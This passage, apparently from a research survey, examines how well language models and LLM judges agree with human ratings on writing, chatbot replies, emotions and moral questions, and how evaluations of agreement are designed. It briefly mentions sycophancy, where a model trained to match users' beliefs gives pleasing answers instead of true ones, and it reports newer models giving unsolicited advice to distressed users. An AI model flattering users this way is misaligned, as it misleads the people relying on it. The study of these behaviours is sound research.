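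Testing whether a model has a fixed view requires examples from two groups with different opinions. If the model's predictions barely change when one group's examples are swapped for the other's, it is ignoring them. Running this test before and after RLVR would show whether the training makes the model more rigid or whether it was rigid already.

Excessive honesty shouldn't affect choices between lotteries, since nobody's feelings are at stake. It therefore can't explain why Binz and colleagues found losses in every area of psychology they examined, though it could add to the losses in conversation. A shift toward textbook answers fits more of the evidence, including the difference between first and later rounds of a game. To link that shift to reasoning training specifically, researchers would need to test the same model immediately before and after a long period of RLVR, on questions where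 the textbook answer differs from the popular one.

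## Do stronger reasoners make better judges of writing and conversation?

Models that are better at recognising correct answers tend to judge everyday chatbot replies more like people do. But reasoning models have shown no advantage over other models in judging creative writing. Training a model to reason about people's preferences may work better, but the best such result comes from a single small model.

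A model agrees with people here if it prefers the same texts or replies. People dislike errors, so a judge can score well just by spotting them. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that clue with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts, ranging from poems and fantasy stories to speeches and product manuals.

Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter discarded any that had serious grammatical errors, had factual inconsistencies or clearly departed from the prompt. Trained annotators then rated the texts from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. A pair of texts entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were similar. The length matching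 seems loose, since the preferred English texts varied three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

Some of the judges were *reward models*, which developers train to score replies, usually for RLHF. A standard reward model outputs a score directly, while a generative one writes out its reasoning first. The other judges were general-purpose models prompted to say which text was better. Guessing would score 50%. Averaged over both languages, the standard reward models scored 52.7% and the prompted models 53.9%. Ying and colleagues report 81.8% for generative reward models, but only one of the three reached that figure, and only in English. The averages in the table are calculated from the individual results.

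| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models, average | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Fourteen prompted models, average | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (generative) | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (generative) | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (generative) | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The three generative models average 67.0% in English. One standard reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6%, level with the 14-billion-parameter generative model. The standard group also includes Nvidia's AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, whose score of 46.8% in English lowers the group's average.

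Both generative models with 7 billion parameters write out their reasoning, but their English scores are 25 points apart, so writing out reasoning can't fully explain the best result. The weaker model started from one that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, while the stronger started from an ordinary Qwen2.5 model. A background in mathematical reasoning therefore didn't help in this comparison, though the two models may differ in other ways.

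### Prompted reasoning models and taste

General-purpose reasoning models were no more accurate than other models. OpenAI's o3, at its high effort setting, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which is not a reasoning model, scored 68.7%, the best result for a prompted judge. Ying and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between reasoning capability and accuracy. They list DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, both reasoning models, as standard models. Correcting this makes little difference, with reasoning models averaging 55.3% in English and the others 55.7%.

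In Chinese, o3 scored 42.0% on 600 pairs, which is too far below 50% to be chance. Either it tended to prefer the texts that the annotators liked less, or some of its answers were unusable and counted as wrong.

Ying and colleagues also conclude that size doesn't help, since models with 27 billion parameters did not consistently beat those with 8 billion. Among the reward models, this comparison uses only one model of each size, and the two come from different families. The larger model's English results are identical to AceMath-7B's in every genre but one, which suggests a copying error. Among generative reward models, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised accuracy by 6 points in English and 12 in Chinese.

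The large differences between genres are also less certain than they look, because some genres seem to contain few pairs. Ying and colleagues call AceMath-7B's score of 18.2% on Chinese poetry a catastrophic failure, but nearly all scores in that genre are multiples of one eleventh, so it seems to contain only 11 pairs, of which AceMath-7B would have got two right. On English scripts, which seem to have 23 pairs, 13 of the 14 prompted models chose the annotators' favourite less than half the time, so the models may judge scripts by shared criteria that differ from the annotators'.

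We also don't know how well a person would do, because the annotators who rated the texts also determined the right answers, and Ying and colleagues report no score for anyone else. If readers often disagree about these pairs, 81.8% could be close to the best possible score.

### Correct replies and popular ones

Reasoning ability seems to matter more when people are judging ordinary chatbot replies. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on pairs of replies from 17 existing collections. Two of these come from a project called PPE: one uses benchmarks with checkable answers to determine the better reply, and the other uses people's choices. The table shows how often some of the judges picked the better reply in these two collections and in a third, which contains people's votes from Chatbot Arena.

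| Judge | Parameters | Checkable answers (PPE) | People's choices (PPE) | People's choices (Arena) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion | 80.9% | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 75.8% | 66.2% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | 56.8% | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 67.0% | 63.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 50.1% | 48.9% | 47.2% |

Across all 21 judges, accuracy on checkable answers and accuracy on people's choices in PPE correlate at 0.73, calculated from the published results. Without the three weakest judges, the correlation falls to 0.57. The remaining 18 differ by up to 26 points on checkable answers but by less than 10 on people's choices. Gemma-3-27B is hardly better than guessing at identifying correct answers, yet it predicts people's choices about as well as Qwen3.5-397B. On the Arena votes, Qwen3.5-4B scores within half a point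 of Kimi-K3, which has 700 times as many parameters.

These figures measure more than taste, because people also ask chatbots for facts and working code, and a judge that can spot a wrong answer will often predict which answer they prefer. A judge's unusable answers also count as errors, which may explain why Qwen3.5-4B scores only 33.7% on people's preferences between summaries, far worse than guessing.

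Cao and colleagues then examined why judges disagreed. They asked each judge which reply had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour and detail. Even when two judges preferred different replies, they agreed on 85.9% of these comparisons. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. They agreed that the second plan was more specific (all 19) and the first more insightful (all 18 who gave a consistent answer), but disagreed about which quality mattered more.

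This would explain why better reasoning brings only limited gains. A judge may detect the same qualities in a text as people do but weigh them differently. When Cao and colleagues used labelled examples to learn new weights for each judge's attribute comparisons, average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. One collection with obvious differences in style contributed much of the gain, but the average gain over the other 16 collections was 4 points. Like van den Burg and colleagues' lookup table, this method did not change the judges.

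The judges probably agree less about attributes than the 85.9% suggests. That figure covers only comparisons in which each judge gave a clear answer that stayed the same when the replies swapped places. When two judges preferred different replies, about 22% of comparisons met this condition. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. Judges who preferred different replies agreed only 66.0% of the time on which final answer was more correct. Some disagreements are therefore about facts, and better reasoning could help settle those.

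### Judges that agree with one another

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows why agreement between several LLM judges can mislead developers, who often take it as a sign that the judges are right. Five models (including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4 and Grok 4) and three people rated the same 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages.

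The judges and people rated answers on three scales. *Task quality* measures whether an answer meets the task's requirements, which a rater can check. *Linguistic acceptability* measures how natural the language is, and *hallucinations* measures whether the answer makes things up. The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

| | A judge and a person | Two judges | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
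|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.418 | 0.530 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.207 | 0.356 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 66% |

On every scale, the judges agree with one another more than with people. On the last two, they agree with one another about as much as people agree with one another, so measuring only the agreement among judges would not reveal that they agree less with people.

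The comparison is fair because each figure is the agreement between two individual raters. Comparing a judge with the average of all three people would raise its score, because averaging cancels some of the noise in individual ratings. The judges would then reach 0.519 on task quality and appear to beat the human level of 0.474. In a fair test, which compared both the best judge and the third person with the average of the other two people, the judge did slightly better on task quality but clearly worse on the other two scales.

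Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that judges come close to people where answers are checkable and fall short where they are subjective. That fits the rest of the evidence, but the study has only one checkable scale. They count hallucinations as subjective, although someone with the right sources could often check for them. Linguistic acceptability is a better example of a subjective scale, and the judges did worst on it.

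Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on human ratings of a separate set of health answers. The models' scores varied about a third as much as people's before training and slightly more than people's afterwards, but their average correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. The human ratings may themselves be unreliable, and the study's design doesn't allow one person's ratings to be compared with another's.

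### What more judges can add

Averaging the scores of several judges cancels their individual errors but leaves the errors they share. Suppose each judge has a correlation of a with a person and b with every other judge, and all the scores are equally spread out. The average of m judges then has a correlation with the person of

a √(m / (1 + (m − 1)b))

As m grows, this approaches a/√b. For linguistic acceptability, the limit is 0.207/√0.356, or about 0.35, so an unlimited panel of such judges would predict a person's ratings about as well as one other person does. An unlimited panel of people would reach √0.357, or about 0.60. For task quality, the two limits are closer, at 0.57 for the judges and 0.69 for people.

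*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) directly measured the value of a panel of LLM judges. It used three collections of language-inference questions, which ask, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, who often disagreed. All 32 models labelled 1,000 questions from each collection, and the study compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of people who did.

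Their measure of error, E, is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of shares, averaged over the questions. A random sample of m people has an average error of J/m, where J is the average of 1 − Σpᵢ² over the questions and the pᵢ are the true shares. A panel with error E is therefore as accurate as a random sample of J/E people.

For a yes-or-no question where a share p of people gives the majority answer, J is 2p(1 − p). If every judge on the panel also gives the majority answer, E is 2(1 − p)², so the panel is worth

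2p(1 − p) / 2(1 − p)² = p / (1 − p) people

When all the judges on a panel choose the answer most people prefer, the panel estimates how people split as accurately, in expected squared error, as a random sample of 9 people if the split is 90/10, but only 1.5 people if it is 60/40. These figures are the same for a panel of three judges or 300.

The panel of 32 models was worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three collections. A partly different panel of 32 models was worth 1.5 people on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Doubling the panel on the language-inference tasks would add the equivalent of at most 0.12 people, if the new models were like the existing ones.

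These numbers apply to the distribution of human answers, so a panel might still be very good at identifying the majority answer. Li and colleagues also told each model to reply with only a label. Asking for percentages might give better results, as it did on sharply divided items in Ni and colleagues' study.

The most accurate individual judges do not make the best panel. For panels of five and seven, Li and colleagues started with the most accurate models and replaced one or two, ranked between 1st and 6th, with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. In every case they found replacements that made the errors more varied, improved the match with people's answers, and slightly raised the panel's accuracy. The strongest models tended to make the same mistakes, so a weaker model with different mistakes was more useful. The accuracy gains were as small as 0.1 percentage points, or one question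 in 1,000, so the increase in variety is the more convincing result.

### Naming an emotion and knowing when people disagree

A single model's repeated answers don't capture human disagreement well either. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models to label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, choosing from 28 categories. They collected 40 answers per comment from each model, at different levels of randomness, and compared them with labels from three to five people. The models also rated 2,000 other sentences from 1 to 5 for qualities such as pleasantness.

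The first column of figures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's labels and people's. The second measures how well the entropy of the model's answers tracks the entropy of people's answers.

| Model | Distance from people's labels | Correlation of uncertainty | Mean error on 1–5 ratings | Correlation for pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 | 0.512 | 0.669 |
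| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 | 0.548 | 0.658 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 | 0.451 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 | 0.412 | 0.486 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 | 0.471 | | |

None of the four prompted models predicts well which comments people will disagree about. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, does about twice as well after training on the same collection of comments. With so few people per comment, the estimate of human uncertainty is rough, so even a perfect model would fall well short of a correlation of 1.

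Qwen3-8B comes closest to people's labels, but this doesn't show that it understands emotions best. It chose "neutral" more often than people did, while the other three models chose it less often. Similarly, in the ratings, the two 8-billion-parameter models have the smallest errors, yet GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku are better at ranking sentences by how pleasant people find them. Middling answers seem to help here, as they did for Llama 3.1 8B on sentences with "if".

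Models tended to agree with people more when comments expressed emotion openly. The correlation between people's and models' labels was between 0.59 and 0.76 for gratitude, which people usually express with words like "thanks", but only 0.05 to 0.18 for realization. Inoshita and colleagues scored each emotion by how closely its name and related words match the comments that express it. Across the 28 categories, these scores had a correlation of 0.51 with agreement between models and people. Models therefore seem to do worse when they have to infer a feeling from context, as a companion or counsellor would need to do.

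### Advice that nobody asked for

A model can also become more capable while getting worse at one part of a conversation. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* compared 49 models in conversations about grief, loneliness and similar troubles. GPT-5.5 played the user for three turns, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the replies from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. One dimension, *advice restraint*, is whether the model listens when the user wants to be heard or rushes to solve the problem.

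Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 3.17. The average over all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32, partly because GPT-5 was better at recalling what the user had said and responding to specifics. Someone choosing a model by its average score would hardly have noticed the drop in advice restraint. Advice restraint also fell by an average of 1.77 points when models from three families played the user, so the drop was not specific to how GPT-5.5 played that role.

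GPT-5 could still hold back when instructed to. When the researchers told it to reflect and validate the user's feelings, and to give advice only on request, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, above GPT-4.1's usual level. The gain was smaller with two other judges, GPT-5.4 (1.67 points) and GLM-5 (1.50 points), so its exact size is uncertain. The effect resembles Ozeki and colleagues' finding that reasoning models came much closer to everyday judgement when told to answer as people naturally would. The later GPT-5.4 recovered 1.71 points without any special instruction.

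Reasoning itself doesn't seem to cause the problem. GPT-5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.1 is not, but they differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Switching thinking on in 11 models produced an average gain of just 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.57. No model got significantly worse, and three improved. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful made them too eager to solve problems, but they did not test this.

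Newer models generally did better. Among 15 Qwen models, the rank correlation of emotional support quality was 0.80 with model generation and 0.57 with parameter count. This differs from the COGGYM results, where size predicted agreement with people and release date added little to the prediction on text. One possible reason is that an LLM judge prefers the style of recent models, whether or not people do.

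The weakest part of the study is its evidence that the judges agree with people. The study checked them against 64 real conversations in which the participants had rated the support themselves. The rank correlation was about 0.40, and a measure that handles tied ratings properly gave only 0.15. Claude's scores for real conversations correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with those of three other judges. The study treats such agreement between judges as a reason to trust their scores, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges can agree with one another about as much as people do and still agree much less with people. The study also comes from a commercial team, working under the company name Cylingo.

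The claim that GPT-5's behaviour changed is better supported than the claim that people would like it less. A separate check on the wording of replies found that GPT-5 offered unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1. People who are grieving or lonely would have to say whether they mind the extra advice, and the study didn't collect their views.

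## When should a model agree with people?

Low agreement with people is a fault only in some jobs. A model that predicts survey answers should match what people say, even when their answers rest on mistakes. A model that advises someone on a moral choice needs good reasons, which may lead it to disagree with most people. Much of the argument comes from applying the standard for one job to another, but there is also a real dispute about whether most people can be wrong on a moral question.

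### Can most people be wrong?

On matters of taste, people's reactions seem to be the only thing a model can get right. If nobody who hears a joke finds it funny, a model that rates it as hilarious is wrong. Much the same goes for offence. Wu and colleagues extend the argument to blame, moral permissibility and how to interpret a sentence, which they say have no answer key. On this view, a model can be wrong about such things only by disagreeing with people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) builds part of this view into its definition of a correct answer. An answer counts as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it.

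The argument is weaker when a judgement depends on facts. For example, how much blame someone deserves depends partly on what they knew, so raters who misread the story will misjudge the blame, even by their own standards.

Raters can also share a prejudice. Suppose they blame a driver more for the same accident when he has a foreign name. A model that ignores the name would then score lower than one that reproduces their bias. The choice of raters matters too. Delphi, a model built to reproduce moral judgements, was trained on 1.75 million judgements, mostly from educated US crowd workers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the project, warns that agreeing with a Western, English-speaking consensus is not the same as moral competence across cultures. A better reasoner should therefore sometimes disagree with the average rater.

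People who take human judgement as the standard can reasonably appeal to considered judgements instead of first reactions. Most raters would presumably withdraw the extra blame if someone showed them that only the name had changed. Philosophers use the term *reflective equilibrium* for the process of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. On this view, people remain the standard, but most of them can be wrong at a given moment. But a table of ratings doesn't record what people would think after reflection. *Limitations of Computational Morality* calls it misguided to put ethics into algorithmic terms through reflective equilibrium without first analysing the moral concepts involved.

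A model's disagreement with people could come from insight or from a mistake, and telling which requires a separate check on its reasoning. In Zhu and Lazar's study, models listed moral considerations that experts missed, which is some reason to take a model's dissent seriously. But Zhu and Lazar also cite research in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity.

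### Disagreement as something to keep

Both of these views involve finding a single answer, but many researchers think a model should represent the disagreement itself. Inoshita and colleagues give the example of a sarcastic comment that one person reads as amused, another as annoyed and a third as neutral. All the annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the 58,011 Reddit comments in the collection they used.

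*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) traces how researchers' attitudes to disagreement among annotators have changed. Early developers of language technology treated it as noise, and later researchers treated it as a signal that could improve a model. Xu and colleagues argue that it should now count as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself. They exclude errors, such as clicking the wrong button or misunderstanding the instructions. In two collections of people's preferences between chatbot replies, more than 30% of examples contain disagreement, and Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that pure error explains less than a quarter of these cases.

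Experimental evidence supports the argument from usefulness, suggesting that disagreement can carry useful information even where there is usually a right answer. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 people to identify images of digits, with about six people per image. They trained small networks on either the majority answer or the spread of answers. On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, one network identified the original digit about 74% of the time after training on the spread, compared with 70% after training on the majority answer. Training on the spread also made the networks' confidence match people's uncertainty better, which Pavlovic and colleagues consider the larger benefit.

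If variation has value in itself, developers should preserve it even if it doesn't improve a model. Xu and colleagues base this claim on pluralism, arguing that variation expresses the diversity of people's values and that a single label replaces it with an artificial consensus. They also point to chatbots' influence on political beliefs and public trust, but that argument is about consequences, so it supports only the weaker claim that variation is important. A better defence of the stronger claim might be that people in a minority are entitled to have their views counted, whether or not the outcome changes.

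Sincere prejudice is the hard case. A rater who blames the driver for having a foreign name hasn't misclicked or misread anything, so his answer isn't an error in this narrow sense, but it's hard to see why the variation it adds is worth preserving for its own sake. A developer who wants to leave out such answers needs a further standard for which disagreements are reasonable.

Xu and colleagues accept that some systems must give one answer, and compare these systems to courts. When judges disagree, the majority issues a binding ruling and the dissenters publish their opinions. A moderation system could similarly remove a post and record why some reviewers would have kept it.

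### Three ways to represent disagreement

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things that a developer might mean by a pluralistic model.

Under *Overton pluralism*, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. This suits advice, where a confident reply could push someone towards one view. The danger is false balance, where the model presents a fringe opinion as equal to a well-supported one. One system produced a range of views by combining a base model, several models for particular communities and another model to summarise their views. The later *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for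 Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views itself.

Under *steerable pluralism*, the model faithfully adopts a view that someone specifies, such as a school of philosophy or the outlook of a particular group. This suits personal assistants and creative writing. Developers have to decide which views to allow, and specifying a view by a broad label, such as a nationality, can produce a stereotype.

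Under *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. If 60% of people say yes, the model says yes in 60% of its replies. This suits simulated surveys, and research on response distributions measures it using distances between the two sets of answers. However, the model also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that someone has to choose the population, and that opinions reflect existing inequalities and change over time.

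A model can satisfy one definition and fail another. A model that gives each user one opinion, drawn at random in the right proportions, is distributionally pluralistic, but no user sees more than one side. Setting out every reasonable view in every reply fixes that, but the replies then don't show how common each view is. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a single model may be unable to meet all three definitions.

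Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after post-training on international opinion surveys and a personality test. In 23 of 24 comparisons, post-training moved the model further from the human distribution. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the comparisons test only distributional pluralism. The same training could have made the models better at adopting a view when instructed to, or at presenting several views.

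### Do models disagree because they reason better?

Low agreement would be less of a concern if models disagreed with people mainly by being right more often. Wu and colleagues found evidence against this in the 11 COGGYM experiments for which the original papers reported accuracy. People were right 79% of the time on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.46). Gemini also matched people's answers more closely in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs (correlation 0.72, 95% interval 0.19 to 0.93). If it disagreed mainly by being right more often, it would have matched them less closely in those experiments.

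With 11 experiments, the direction of this relationship is fairly clear but its strength is not. Based on the interval, relative accuracy could explain anywhere from 4% to 86% of the variation in fit. The comparison of average accuracy is also imprecise. Based on a range calculated from the p-value, Gemini's true average could be anywhere from about 23 points below people's to 11 points above.

We should also expect a positive correlation when a model is mostly less accurate than people. On a question with two options, if a share h of people and a share a of the model's answers are correct, the total variation distance between the two distributions of answers is |h − a|. Suppose 80% of people are right. A model that is right 60% of the time is at a distance of 0.20, and improving to 80% reduces the distance to zero. Improving further increases the distance again, until it reaches 0.20 at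 100% accuracy. Agreement therefore rises with accuracy up to the human level and falls beyond it. A linear correlation could fail to show the fall if only a few experiments lie beyond that point.

Wu and colleagues also chose experiments on which people perform nearly as well as possible, which leaves a model little room to do better. So their test is reasonable evidence that Gemini's disagreements with people on these 11 experiments came largely from its own mistakes. It is weak evidence about tasks on which people often err, such as judging arguments that sound right but are formally invalid.

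The graph doesn't directly apply to questions without a right answer, such as how much blame someone deserves, because they have no accuracy to plot. Extending it to them would mean assuming that a model that resembles people on checkable questions will also resemble them on moral ones, which is the point in dispute.

On moral values, some evidence points in the other direction. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of people, using a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models relied on different concerns from the people, and the differences grew as models became more capable. This doesn't show that capable models have better values, because the same pattern would appear if developers had trained their most capable models more heavily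 towards one moral outlook.

### Which standard fits which job?

When a model's job is to predict how a population will respond, it should be judged against that population's response distribution. For example, a pollster who wants to know how many people believe a conspiracy theory needs a model that predicts their answers, including the false ones.

When a model's job is to serve one user, it should match that person's tastes and values rather than the average person's. It shouldn't agree with the user's factual mistakes, though. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how training models to match users' beliefs can produce *sycophancy*, in which a model gives answers that please people instead of true ones. Matching someone's past decisions may not be enough either. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies steerable pluralism to organisations and reports that, in one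 domain, models' outputs were about equally accurate even though their decision processes matched the organisation's to very different degrees. Such models could give different answers on new cases.

When the job is to moderate for a community, someone has to combine the members' views into one decision. Sorensen and colleagues propose treating the members as a jury. Write jᵢ for how satisfied member i would be with a decision. One family of formulas for the jury's overall welfare is

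w = (mean of jᵢ^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, and when α is 1, it gives the geometric mean. Raising α gives more weight to the least satisfied members, and as α approaches infinity, only the least satisfied member counts. In an invented example, a comment mocks two members of a group of ten. If the comment stays up, those two have a satisfaction of 0.1 and the other eight have 0.9. If the moderator removes it, the two have 0.8 and the other eight have 0.6.

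| | Keep the comment | Remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Members who prefer this | 8 | 2 |
| Average satisfaction (α = 0) | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Least satisfied member (α → ∞) | 0.10 | 0.60 |

A model that matches the majority label or maximises average satisfaction keeps the comment. A community that wants to protect members from harassment might choose a higher α and remove it. So a moderation model can disagree with most members and still do what the community asked for.

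When a model advises on a moral choice, its reasons matter as well as its verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements. One alternative is an expert rubric like MoReBench's, which gives credit for the considerations a model raises instead of its conclusion.

A model can match people's verdicts while giving different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from people and models on 500 moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of them. For everyday actions judged to be wrong, people and models also chose the principles that explained why, such as harm or breaking a promise. The overlap between their choices, measured as the number of principles both named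 divided by the number either named, averaged 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people, and 0.69 between two of the three leading models. The models' reasons differed from people's only somewhat more than people's differed from one another's. The larger difference was that the leading models' reasons were much more alike than people's were.

Whether a model should agree with people depends largely on its job, as the following dilemma shows. Rosa discovers that her friend's husband had an affair, which is now over. Should she tell her friend? Suppose 60% of people would tell her and 40% wouldn't, and an online forum whose members vote on such questions splits the same way. Rosa herself believes in staying out of other people's marriages.

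| Job | "Tell her", every time | "60% would tell her, 40% wouldn't" | The main reasons on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what people would do | fails, with a distance of 0.40 | passes, with a distance of 0 | fails, as it gives no percentages |
| Give the forum's majority ruling | passes | gives the vote but no ruling | fails |
| Answer as Rosa would | fails | fails | fails |
| Help Rosa think it through | fails, as it gives no reasons | fails, as it gives no reasons | passes |

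If Rosa hears the reasons and then asks the model for its own recommendation, the table no longer helps. Someone who takes majority judgement as the standard would want the model to say "tell her", but someone who thinks the majority can be wrong would first want to know whether the reasons for telling her are the better ones.

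## What would an evaluation need in order to measure agreement?

An evaluation of agreement needs many raters per item, an estimate of how much people agree with one another, and more than one way of asking the models each question. To test whether reasoning training affects agreement, it also needs pairs of models that differ only in that training. SIMBENCH and COGGYM each lack at least one of these.

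The designer first has to decide what job the model should do, because the job determines whose answers to compare the model's answers with. The designer then has to decide how to allocate a limited number of human ratings.

### More items or more raters?

Most test sets have between one and five ratings per item. A designer who can afford 1,000 ratings could instead have 100 people rate each of ten comments. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated both designs in *Forest vs Tree* to see which better distinguishes two models.

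The team, from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, started with five collections of real ratings. One has 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity. DICES has 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, and D3code has 4,554 items rated for offensiveness by people from 21 countries. The other two contain answers to different questions about 2,000 tweets on jobs.

For each collection, Pandita and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how people's answers vary and used it to generate answers for a set of human raters and two simulated models, A and B. Model A's answers came from the same distribution as the human raters', so no model could do better, while model B's came from that distribution with random noise added. A reliable evaluation should find that A is better. They repeated each simulated evaluation many times and checked whether the difference between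 A and B was statistically significant. The table gives the smallest number of ratings that was enough to detect the difference, and the number of raters per item that worked best with that many ratings.

| Collection | Answer options | Majority accuracy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES | 3 | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
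| D3code | 2 | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Job tweets, first question | 5 | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Job tweets, third question | 12 | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

For every collection, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that around 1,000 ratings can be enough if the designer splits them well.

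These figures are a best case because they apply to a model B with a lot of noise, and smaller differences need more data. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of numerical ratings, found that even with 1,000 items, a significant difference in mean absolute error required at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. As a rule of thumb, halving the difference between two models quadruples the number of ratings needed.

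The best splits also leave very few items. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only eight comments, and with 240 raters per item, 250 ratings cover just one. That can work in a simulation where the same kind of noise affects every item. Real models match people well on some items and badly on others, so a real evaluation needs many more items. Pandita and colleagues have not tested their results on new ratings, which they say their laboratory cannot afford to collect.

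The same person usually rates many items. If one rater is unusually strict, all of that person's ratings shift together, and an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of its results. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling real raters along with their ratings. On the toxicity comments, which the same people had rated in batches of 20, this raised the number of ratings needed for majority accuracy from 500 to 2,500. For two metrics that compare whole distributions, the number rose from 500 to 1,000. Designers should therefore give every rater a permanent identifier, which many published collections lack.

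### Why the metric matters

Majority accuracy depends only on which answer is more popular, and a single rater is often enough to find that out. Suppose that every item has two options and splits people 80/20. One rater gives the majority answer with a probability of 0.80, and a vote among five raters gives it with a probability of 0.94. If the answer key is right with probability c, a gap between two models' true accuracies shrinks on average by a factor of

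2c − 1

The measured gap is therefore 60% of the true one with one rater and 88% with five. But 1,000 ratings cover 1,000 items in the first case and only 200 in the second, and random error falls with the square root of the number of items. Relative to that error, the gap is proportional to

0.60 × √1000 ≈ 19 with one rater

0.88 × √200 ≈ 12.5 with five raters

So the single rater is the better choice, even though the answer key contains more mistakes.

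This advantage shrinks when there are more options, because one person is then less likely to choose the most popular answer. In simulated collections with one dominant answer, the best number of raters for majority accuracy rose from 1 with two options to 10 with five and 80 with twelve. Majority accuracy also worked best with many raters per item when Pandita and colleagues resampled real ratings instead of generating them from a fitted distribution (40 on DICES and 100 on D3code). The simulator is public, so designers can run it on a small pilot sample of their own ratings first.

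In a distribution metric, by contrast, the rating errors don't cancel out. Suppose people truly split 60/40 on every item. The table shows the average total variation distance (TVD) that three models would get against panels of different sizes.

| Raters per item | Says 60/40 (correct) | Always gives the majority answer | Says 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
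| 10 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

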